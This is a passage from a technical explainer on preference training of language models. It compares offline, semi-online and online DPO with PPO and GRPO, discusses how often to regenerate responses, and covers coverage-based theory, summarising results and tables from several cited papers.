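The hours measure the GPU time each run took to converge. In Min Length, DPO with fresh pairs reached the same result as DPO with fixed pairs in less than a third of the time. In Skew Length, the fixed-pair run converged sooner but to a worse result, though its final length varied a lot (the paper gives a spread of 14.0).

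These times partly resolve the question that Google DeepMind left open, but the tasks unusually favor online training because the policy learns to write shorter responses, which eventually take almost no time to generate. Fresh samples can't be expected to save time when responses are long, as in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, where generation took most of the compute.

A more realistic test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. More frequent sampling again gave higher scores from a gold reward model. The test compared fresher with staler samples using two reinforcement learning-style methods, so it doesn't directly compare DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on fresh ones.

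### Learning from rejected responses

Tajwar and colleagues studied the use of rejected responses separately. On fixed data, DPO beat simply imitating the preferred responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and roughly matched it in Mode Length. DPO also did better on AlpacaFarm and, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on UltraFeedback. Fresh samples and rejected responses each helped, and combining them worked best on the artificial tasks that required a large change.

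Their experiments also qualify Google DeepMind's finding that chosen responses become less likely. DPO lowered the probability of both responses with the small Pythia model, but with the Mistral model it raised the chosen response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. The researchers attribute the difference to Mistral's larger size and to pairs whose responses differed more, since UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's response with a weaker one's.

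Ordinary preference training probably resembles Min Length more than Mode Length. As Tajwar and colleagues note, judges tend to favor longer responses than the starting model usually writes, so the preferred responses are some distance from its typical output. They add that on-policy sampling then also needs preference data covering more than that typical output. Otherwise, the reward model has to score responses unlike any it was trained on.

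### Why PPO against DPO is a different comparison

Comparisons of PPO with DPO, which many people cite as evidence for online training, change the training algorithm as well as the source of the responses. Google DeepMind avoided PPO because it needs fresh samples by design and so has no obvious offline version for comparison.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. They illustrate a weakness of DPO with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. DPO reaches its lowest possible loss whenever the second response's probability is zero. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss,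 although the third response isn't in the dataset. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so this is an extreme case. The effect was milder in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about unseen responses, but PPO limited their effect by measuring the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

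Xu and colleagues also found that DPO works better when the preference data is closer to the model's own outputs. This finding is more relevant to the choice between fixed and fresh data than their PPO results are. According to Tajwar and colleagues, Xu and colleagues address the problem by collecting new DPO samples from the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues recommend sampling from the current policy instead, because the reference model may seldom generate the best responses.

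The PPO results depended on careful tuning. Xu and colleagues normalized the reward signal, used large batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The last change lets the policy move further from the SFT model than a fixed reference would. Their best-known result, a rise from 16.4% to 22.4% on a set of programming contests, is an improvement over AlphaCode, an older system, not DPO.

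Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison using the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. The PPO runs used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs and took their prompts from the same dataset. Scores are averages over six skill categories, which cover 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

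| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It gained 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning but lost 2.5 in truthfulness. On HH, the dataset in the CS336 supplement, the two methods scored almost the same.

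The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. For single-pass training, replacing HH with UltraFeedback would probably improve the model more than replacing DPO with PPO.

Improving the reward model didn't help much either. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell slightly, to 61.6.

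The PPO policies were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain some of their gains. The comparison does not show whether the fresh samples, the reward model or the PPO update caused this.

Ai2 and Meta later got better results from DPO than from PPO, but tuning and reward models also changed, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of fresh samples. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping the DPO loss and changing only how often they sampled new responses from the model.

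## How often the responses need to be regenerated

With DPO, a developer can set the synchronization interval $s$ anywhere from 1 (fully online) to $\infty$ (offline). Training in a few long rounds lies between these extremes. If it brings most of the benefit of fresh samples, developers can avoid constantly sampling from a new model.

### New responses at every update

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO at $s = 1$. For each update, the policy wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts. A larger language model judged every pair in both orders, and the average of its scores decided which response was better. The update was ordinary DPO, which treats the two responses as fixed text. The updated policy then wrote the next batch.

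The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of a Google language model, and the judge was the large version, PaLM 2-L. For comparison, the researchers ran offline DPO on public datasets of response pairs with human verdicts. Human raters then compared the best policy from each kind of training:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Average quality (1 to 5), online | Average quality (1 to 5), offline |
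|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On summarization, offline DPO led for about the first 4,000 updates. Its win rate against the SFT model then dropped sharply, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting, while online DPO kept improving. However, online training needed a lot of judging. The policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 newly judged pairs at this batch size.

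These leads can't be credited only to regenerating responses during training. Guo and colleagues describe two mismatches in offline training. The dataset's responses came from other models, so they don't match the policy even at the start, and the policy then moves further from them with every update. Online training removes both mismatches. The online policy also learned from PaLM 2-L's preference labels, while the offline policy learned from human ones.

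Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO depended on the training judge. On summarization, with Google's Gemini Pro comparing the results, online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L was the training judge. It won only 46.7% with the smaller PaLM 2-S as the judge, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. All three online policies trained on new responses at every update, so fresh samples didn't make up for a weak judge on this task. On helpfulness, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its judge still won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO.

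### Changing only the interval

Lanchantin and colleagues removed the first mismatch by having the starting model write the responses even in the offline runs. That model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they trained separately on chat and on mathematics.

The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and ran for 1,500 training updates of 32 pairs each. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

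The math problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection. A program checked the answers, and the researchers paired a random correct response to each problem with a random incorrect one. They skipped a problem in any update where its responses were all correct or all wrong. They also trained a model with GRPO at $s = 1$, using eight responses per problem.

These are the percentages of math problems that each model solved, with standard errors in parentheses:

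| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO, $s = \infty$ | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
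| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Refreshing the model that generates the responses once every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. On MATH500, the two differed by 0.2 points, far less than the errors. Offline DPO improved on the starting model but finished about five points behind both. The AMC23 scores show the same pattern, but their errors are too large to support a conclusion on their own.

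The errors measure the variation from sampling 50 answers to each problem. They don't include the variation between training runs, so a difference of one or two points between two settings could still be chance.

The chat results come from two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, each with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for response length:

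| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.6) | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, $s = \infty$ | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.6) | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.5) | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.5) | 60.1 | 50.4 |
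| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.4) | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The headings of the two middle columns appear to be swapped in the paper. The order here is based on the format of the errors and on another table in the paper, which lists 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores. The 95% confidence intervals for ArenaHard extend at most 2.9 points in either direction.

Going from offline DPO to $s = 10$ raised the first AlpacaEval score by 28.4 points, and going from $s = 10$ to $s = 1$ added only 1.5. The second and third columns show much the same pattern, but in the last column the score rose by 4.8 points at $s = 10$ and by another 7.4 at $s = 1$. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, and most of their measurements support this. But $s = 5$ did worse than $s = 10$ on AlpacaEval and better on ArenaHard, so one run per setting isn't enough to detect small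 effects of the interval.

### What the offline runs leave out

The chat experiment is better controlled than the math experiment because all its DPO runs used the same fixed reference model. In the math experiment, the reference model stayed fixed for offline DPO, but for semi-online and online DPO the researchers updated it whenever they updated the model that generated the responses. Each update resets the KL penalty, so offline DPO's weaker math results may come partly from the penalty constraining it more tightly.

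Neither experiment includes responses from other models. A CS336 student who trains on Anthropic's HH data also faces the first mismatch that Guo and colleagues describe, and these results don't show how much that mismatch hurts performance.

The word "semi-online" can also mislead readers about how few renewals were enough. If the model that generates responses is renewed every ten updates, it is renewed about 150 times over 1,500 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues tried $s = 100$ for chat, which would have meant about 15 renewals, but found training too unstable with their chat settings. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, the policy would have gone through the whole set about three times between renewals.

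Constantly regenerating the responses also improves only what the judge rewards. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the model's MATH500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When the researchers mixed math problems and chat prompts in the same batches, the MATH500 score rose to 57.3, close to the result of training on math alone. The AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 65.6, slightly above the result of training on chat alone.

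### Keeping frequent renewal stable

DPO runs often diverged suddenly in these experiments. The most useful remedy was a change to Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam makes each weight's step proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose that $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ have both shrunk to $10^{-6}$ because the policy has little left to learn from the current pairs. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the ratio is still 0.99, so Adam takes almost a full step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the ratio is about 0.01. The researchers used the larger value for mathematics. It slows training down, but a developer can compensate with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update.

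Updating the reference model also helped. When it stayed fixed during online math training, responses could suddenly become very short, and the policy's score on held-out problems fell. Early in training, short responses were more often correct than long ones, and the policy evidently learned to favor shortness itself. In chat training, responses tended to get longer instead, so the researchers picked the version of each model with the best length-adjusted reward.

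Math training also reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same response every time, so it soon stops producing both correct and incorrect responses that can be paired for training. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy didn't reliably solve the problem. The fall didn't appear in offline DPO, but the researchers measured entropy on responses from the model that generates the training data. That model never changes in offline DPO, so the policy's own entropy could have fallen without affecting the measurement.

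The NLL term that Meta added to Llama 3's DPO loss didn't help here, probably because the chosen responses lost little probability without it. Using every combination of correct and incorrect responses instead of one random pair didn't help either.

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 more for generating responses, or 16 when they trained on mathematics and chat together. OLMo 3 used more GPUs for generation than for training, but its responses were much longer than those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who set a limit of 2,048 tokens for mathematics and 1,024 for chat. Developers gain more from efficient generation when responses are longer.

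### How old can a response be?

A longer interval makes it easier to generate responses in parallel. The weights that generate them stay the same for $s$ updates, so many GPUs can answer all the prompts for that period at once, without waiting for policy updates. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the time saved to grow with $s$, depending on the software.

Asynchronous training also relies on being able to use slightly old responses. One group of GPUs writes responses while another updates the policy. If writing a batch and training on it each take 30 seconds, doing both at the same time cuts the time per update from 60 seconds to 30. The policy then learns from responses that are one update old. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning works this way.

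With an interval of $s$ updates, the weights used to generate a response are on average $(s-1)/2$ updates old, which is 4.5 updates at $s = 10$ and 49.5 at $s = 100$. The results for mathematics suggest that DPO can tolerate an average age of 49.5 updates.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* describes a different test of how well training tolerates outdated responses. Google DeepMind replayed an online run's pairs in their original order, in completely random order, and at levels of shuffling in between. At a given KL divergence, performance stayed close to that of online training when the pairs were mildly shuffled, but fell clearly once they were shuffled enough.

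The paper describes this limit only in general terms, so a developer can't use it to choose a value of $s$. Complete shuffling is certainly far beyond the limit, since it moves a batch by about 1,300 updates on average in a run of 4,000. Shuffling also differs from ordinary staleness because it gives the policy some responses from later versions of the model, which the policy might not write itself until much later in training, whereas a renewal interval only produces responses from earlier versions.

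The tolerance probably depends on the task, as it did in Tajwar and colleagues' PPO experiments, and on how fast the policy changes. Ten updates at a high learning rate can change a policy more than 100 at a low one, so a value of $s$ that works in one setup may fail in another.

### Gains from one round to the next

Counting in rounds is more natural for a small project. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report mathematics scores after each of three rounds. They began with single rounds, in which each model wrote eight responses to every problem in the MATH training set, and they paired good responses with bad ones in several ways and trained with DPO.

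The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. The average score on four math benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 64.0 for Qwen2.5-7B with the best way of making pairs, and from 49.0 to 54.1 for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose only from 25.4 to 26.5. Tu and colleagues suspect that this Llama model seldom checks or corrects its own reasoning, so its responses contained little for DPO to strengthen. Lanchantin and colleagues got a larger gain from offline DPO with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

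The three-round experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A response's overall score was the lowest of its step scores.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | Average | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.2 | 86.4 | 55.6 | 20.6 | 56.7 | |
| After round 1 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 62.7 | +6.0 |
| After round 2 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 28.7 | 64.0 | +1.3 |
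| After round 3 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 65.8 | +1.8 |

The first round produced about two-thirds of the total gain. The third seems to have helped more than the second, but most of its gain came from Minerva Math. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains from the three rounds were 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points, in order. The model gave one answer to each problem, and the paper reports no error estimates for these scores. On MATH500, one point is five problems, so the later gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

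The researchers also had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. On MATH500, this raised the starting model's score to 78.4. The same method gave 81.4 after round 1, 80.6 after round 2 and 81.0 after round 3. The later rounds improved the model's single answers but not its majority answers, which suggests that they mostly taught it to give its usual answer more reliably. GSM8K and Gaokao 2023 show a similar pattern, but on Minerva Math the majority answers improved in every round.

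Each of these rounds also retrained the reward model on about 7,500 new responses labeled by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. The reward model's score on a test of finding errors in solutions rose from 73.6 to 80.0 over the three rounds. Some of the gains in rounds 2 and 3 may therefore come from the better reward model rather than from fresh responses.

### Six rounds of DPO against reinforcement learning

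In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues replaced the reward model with an answer checker, which stayed the same throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2, about the same as the scores of two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning and the same amount of data.

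| Method | Average score | GPUs and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 | 4 A800 for 18 to 21 hours | 72 to 84 |
| PURE-VR, reinforcement learning | 47.7 | 8 A100 for 1 day | 192 |
| SimpleRL-Zero, reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 32 H100 for 1.5 days | 1,152 |

Each DPO round took 2 to 2.5 hours for sampling and one hour for training, which accounts for the total DPO time. DPO needed about 14 to 16 times fewer GPU-hours than SimpleRL-Zero, and the H100 is also a faster GPU than the A800. DPO needed only 2.3 to 2.7 times fewer GPU-hours than PURE-VR, so much of the difference between DPO and SimpleRL-Zero must come from how each group set up its training.

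The claim of equal performance is weaker than the averages suggest. Two of the five benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24, contain only 40 and 30 problems, so one problem is worth 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24. On the three larger benchmarks, the averages are 49.0 for DPO, 49.4 for SimpleRL-Zero and 52.8 for PURE-VR. Reinforcement learning may have been clearly better than DPO in the case of PURE-VR and about equal in the case of SimpleRL-Zero.

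Performance had nearly stopped improving after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last one to get more varied responses, and they report further gains. We can't tell how much three more rounds at 0.7 would have improved performance, but the plateau suggests that a new batch helps less when it closely resembles the last one.

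### How much do a few renewals capture?

Training on a single batch of the model's own responses brings a large part of the benefit. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on MATH500 and 44% on the NuminaMath test set. For chat, the share ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Most of the remaining gain didn't require generating new responses with the latest model at every update. In mathematics, replacing the generating model with the latest version every 100 updates achieved at least 90% of the difference between offline and online DPO on the two larger test sets. In chat, replacing it every ten updates achieved more than 90% in three of the four measurements and 39% in the fourth.

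It is less clear whether two or three rounds would work as well. Tu and colleagues used batches of 256, so if each problem gave one pair and each round made one pass through them, a round lasted only about 30 updates. Six rounds would then total fewer than 200 updates, giving the policy little time to drift from its data. A student with 20,000 pairs and batches of 64 would make over 300 updates per round, three times the longest interval Lanchantin and colleagues tested, apart from never regenerating the responses. Splitting the same prompts into three rounds of about 100 updates would bring the student's schedule within the tested range without requiring more responses.

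## Why fresh samples can help

Suppose a student has 10,000 response pairs that people have judged. The student trains a reward model on these pairs, samples 50,000 new pairs from the policy, and uses the reward model to label the better response in each. There are now 60,000 labeled pairs, but people judged only 10,000 of them. The other labels are derived from those judgments, so it seems the policy could have learned just as much from the original pairs.

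Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, relate this puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Anything a program computes from a dataset contains no more information about the dataset's source than the dataset does. A reward model therefore can't add information about human preferences, and neither can sampling from the policy. Yet online training did better than offline training in Google DeepMind's experiments, where the online judge had learned from the same labels as the offline policy.

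The puzzle arises only if the judge learned from old labels. When people judge the new responses, each round adds information about their preferences. A program that checks answers against known solutions also supplies new, correct labels each round. In both cases, the question is why labeling a fresh response helps more than adding another label to an old one.

### When each round brings new labels

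Suppose only one kind of response to a prompt is good, and the starting model writes it with probability 0.01. If the model writes two responses, the chance that exactly one is good is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or 1.98%. In nearly all other pairs, both responses are bad. A judge can still prefer one of them, but the pair contains no good response for the policy to learn from. If a later model writes good responses with probability 0.2, 32% of its pairs contain exactly one.

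Suppose the student can pay for 10,000 comparisons. If the starting model writes all the responses, about 198 pairs contain exactly one good response. The student could instead use 5,000 comparisons on the starting model's responses, train on them, and use the other 5,000 on the new model's responses. If training raised the probability of a good response to 0.2, the two batches would contain about 99 and 1,600 such pairs. That is 1,699 in total, more than eight times as many for the same labeling budget.

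This example assumes that the first 5,000 comparisons improve the policy that much. Sampling more responses per prompt would also help. With eight responses from the starting model, the chance of at least one good response is 7.7%, but the model has to generate four times as much text as it would for a pair.

The starting model in this example has poor coverage because its responses seldom resemble those a better policy would give. Training for more epochs on the same pairs doesn't improve coverage, but a second round does, because the new responses come from a better policy.

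### From better coverage to faster learning

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument for iterative DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their target is the best policy for the true preferences under a KL penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance between a policy's parameters and the target's. The constant $C$ is larger when the starting policy covers the target less well.

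A learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. This limit holds for any offline method, including DPO. For on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues summarize the requirement as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which grows much more slowly as the acceptable error shrinks. Their full result has another term:

$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

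Here $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The extra term matters when the learner needs high precision. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, the formulas give these numbers of labels:

| Acceptable error | Offline | On-policy | Offline divided by on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 26 |
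| $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 100,000,000 | 250,000 | 400 |

At an error of 0.1, poor coverage determines how many labels on-policy DPO needs. At 0.01, the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ is larger than the coverage term. At smaller errors, both methods need 100 times as many labels to reduce the error tenfold, and the ratio between their label counts stays at $C/R^2 = 400$. Kim and colleagues call the difference between the methods exponential, but only the factor that multiplies $C$ differs exponentially.

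### Shrinking regions around the target

The proof follows the policy through successive rounds:

1. At the start of a round, the policy lies within some distance $r$ of the target.
2. The closer the policy is guaranteed to be, the better its worst possible coverage of the target.
3. With better coverage, the same number of labels gives a more accurate estimate of the target.
4. After training, the policy therefore lies within a smaller distance, and the next round starts from there.

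If $C(r)$ is the worst coverage among policies within distance $r$, the distance after the next round satisfies

$$r_{\text{next}}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\, C(r),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels in the round and $A$ collects the other factors. Kim and colleagues show that $C(r)$ is never more than $e^{2r}$. For illustration, suppose it equals that value, the first policy is at distance 3, and a batch is just large enough to bring the distance down to 1.

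The second batch reduces the distance to 0.14 and the third to 0.06. If the starting policy wrote the responses for all three batches, $C(r)$ would stay at its initial value of 403. The distance after three batches would be 0.58, and reaching 0.06 would take about 300 batches.

Further rounds of this size would hardly help the on-policy learner, whose distance would settle at about 0.05. Coverage is then nearly perfect, and the remaining error comes from randomness in the preference labels. Only a larger batch would reduce this error. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more labels in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

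Both learners still need a first batch of roughly $C$ labels. If the starting model almost never writes a good response, the first round can't improve the policy enough to make the second round more informative.

### How far the theorem applies

Kim and colleagues assume linear softmax policies, where each response has a fixed list of numerical features and training changes only the weight on each feature. Training a language model also changes the features themselves, so the theorem describes a simplified version of one. The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the target policy.

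The judge must also be an exact preference oracle, meaning that its verdicts follow the true preference probabilities. The verdicts can be noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but not systematically wrong. If they are systematically wrong, the policy learns the judge's preferences instead. When the judge is a frozen reward model, the theorem therefore predicts how quickly the policy adopts the reward model's preferences, whether or not people share them.

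Kim and colleagues proved the offline limit for a worst case, in which the starting policy rarely generates the responses it needs to learn about. An ordinary SFT model may generate those responses much more often, which would reduce the advantage of fresh samples.

The proof uses the original reference model in every round, but some developers replace it with the latest policy. If each round found the exact optimum, three rounds with a new reference model each time would multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ three times, where $r$ is now the response's score. This is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by three. After enough rounds, the policy would give only the highest-scoring response.

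Kim and colleagues see signs of this with REBEL, a related method that trains on score differences and updates the reference model. REBEL's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.81 after three rounds and fell to 42.90 after five. When they subtracted the part of the training scores that the policy had already learned, the AlpacaEval score kept rising, to 44.07 after five rounds.

They also propose mixing the policy's responses with others they calculate to be especially informative. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. The method requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they don't use it in their language-model experiments.

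### More rounds against more epochs

Kim and colleagues compared several rounds of DPO with several epochs on one batch. For summarization, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two summaries of each post, and a larger reward model chose between them. The on-policy model trained for five rounds, while the off-policy model trained for five epochs on the responses from the first round. GPT-5 mini compared their summaries with the SFT model's. Across five repetitions, the on-policy model finished well ahead of the off-policy model, which got worse after its first epoch.

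A second experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback:

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97 | 75.89 | 52.46 |
| Off-policy DPO, three epochs | 41.26 | 76.50 | 57.16 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 76.80 | 53.62 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 77.41 | 54.87 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 77.33 | 55.54 |

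The successive rounds added 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval. We would expect smaller gains in later rounds if the policy is getting closer to a target, but these scores don't measure the distance in the theorem. Off-policy DPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The summarization experiment gave both models the same amount of training, but over five rounds the on-policy model received five times as many labeled pairs as the off-policy model. The theorem compares learners by how many labels they need, so a direct test would give the off-policy model five times as many pairs from the starting policy. The results support new rounds over repeated epochs, but they don't show that rounds beat a single larger batch.

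### Samples that nobody judges

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that fresh samples can help even without labels. They use coverage to explain why DPO can move the policy too far from the reference model.

The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires samples from the current policy. DPO starts from an objective with this penalty, but its loss includes only responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly measure how the policy changes on other responses.

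Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses. The reference model sometimes writes the first two but never the third. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the DPO policy's implied scores for the first two responses are both too low by only 0.01. The policy then gives each of them $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ times its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO loss is still no higher than for the ideal policy, because the two equal errors cancel.

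Xu and colleagues showed that DPO can favor a response outside the dataset. Song and colleagues add that this can happen even when the policy's implied scores are almost correct for every response the reference model generates.

To rule it out, DPO needs the reference model to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$, where $C$ is not too large. Song and colleagues call this condition global coverage. It is unrealistic for a language model. If one possible response has a probability of $10^{-50}$, then $C$ must be at least $10^{50}$.

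Online RLHF needs good coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most $2B$. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, so it exceeds this maximum gain once the divergence is above $2B/\beta$, and the best policy stays within that limit. For $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20.

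The researchers tested the idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but also samples responses from the current policy, which nobody judges, and uses them to calculate a KL penalty. On summarization, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, they report these averages over three runs:

| Pythia model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
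|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4 for DPO. HyPO received no extra preference labels, so new information about the judge can't explain the improvement. The result for the smaller model is less certain because the win rates varied by up to 2.5 points between runs.

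Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one PPO achieved in an earlier study with a similar setup. Controlling the KL divergence therefore seems to explain only some of the benefit of online training.

### A judge with nothing new to add

Swamy and colleagues identify conditions under which online training should have no advantage. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same preferences, and training must find the exact optimum for both. Every policy then corresponds to a reward function, as in the derivation of DPO, so fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

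They then came as close to these conditions as they could, using Pythia models and a dataset of summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same pairs, and the reward model had only one extra layer. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was used as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. All other settings matched those of offline DPO.

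Online DPO still won more comparisons over three runs per method, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. A second stage of DPO on the trained policy's own responses also beat a second epoch on the original pairs. The policy had already learned from the human labels, but a reward model trained on those same labels could still improve it.

Both methods in this experiment used the DPO loss, so a better training algorithm can't explain the difference in results. Both also used the same kind of KL regularization, although the online version measured divergence from whichever policy generated the responses.

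Swamy and colleagues also tested whether more samples simply made the policy easier to train. They added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training data, and labeled the new responses with the reward model. The win rate barely changed. Ai2 found that new prompts improved Tülu 3, but it used GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o's judgments weren't based on the existing labels.

In another test, the SFT model wrote all the original responses and GPT-4o labeled them. Online DPO from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. This is unsurprising, because both used responses from the same model and differed only in whether GPT-4o or the reward model labeled them. But sampling again after offline DPO still improved the policy. Of these experiments, this is the closest to adding a second round to single-pass training, and it required no new labels from GPT-4o.

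### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from learning a judge first. Their argument has four premises:

1. For many tasks, the rule for recognizing a good response is simpler than the rule for writing one.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones.
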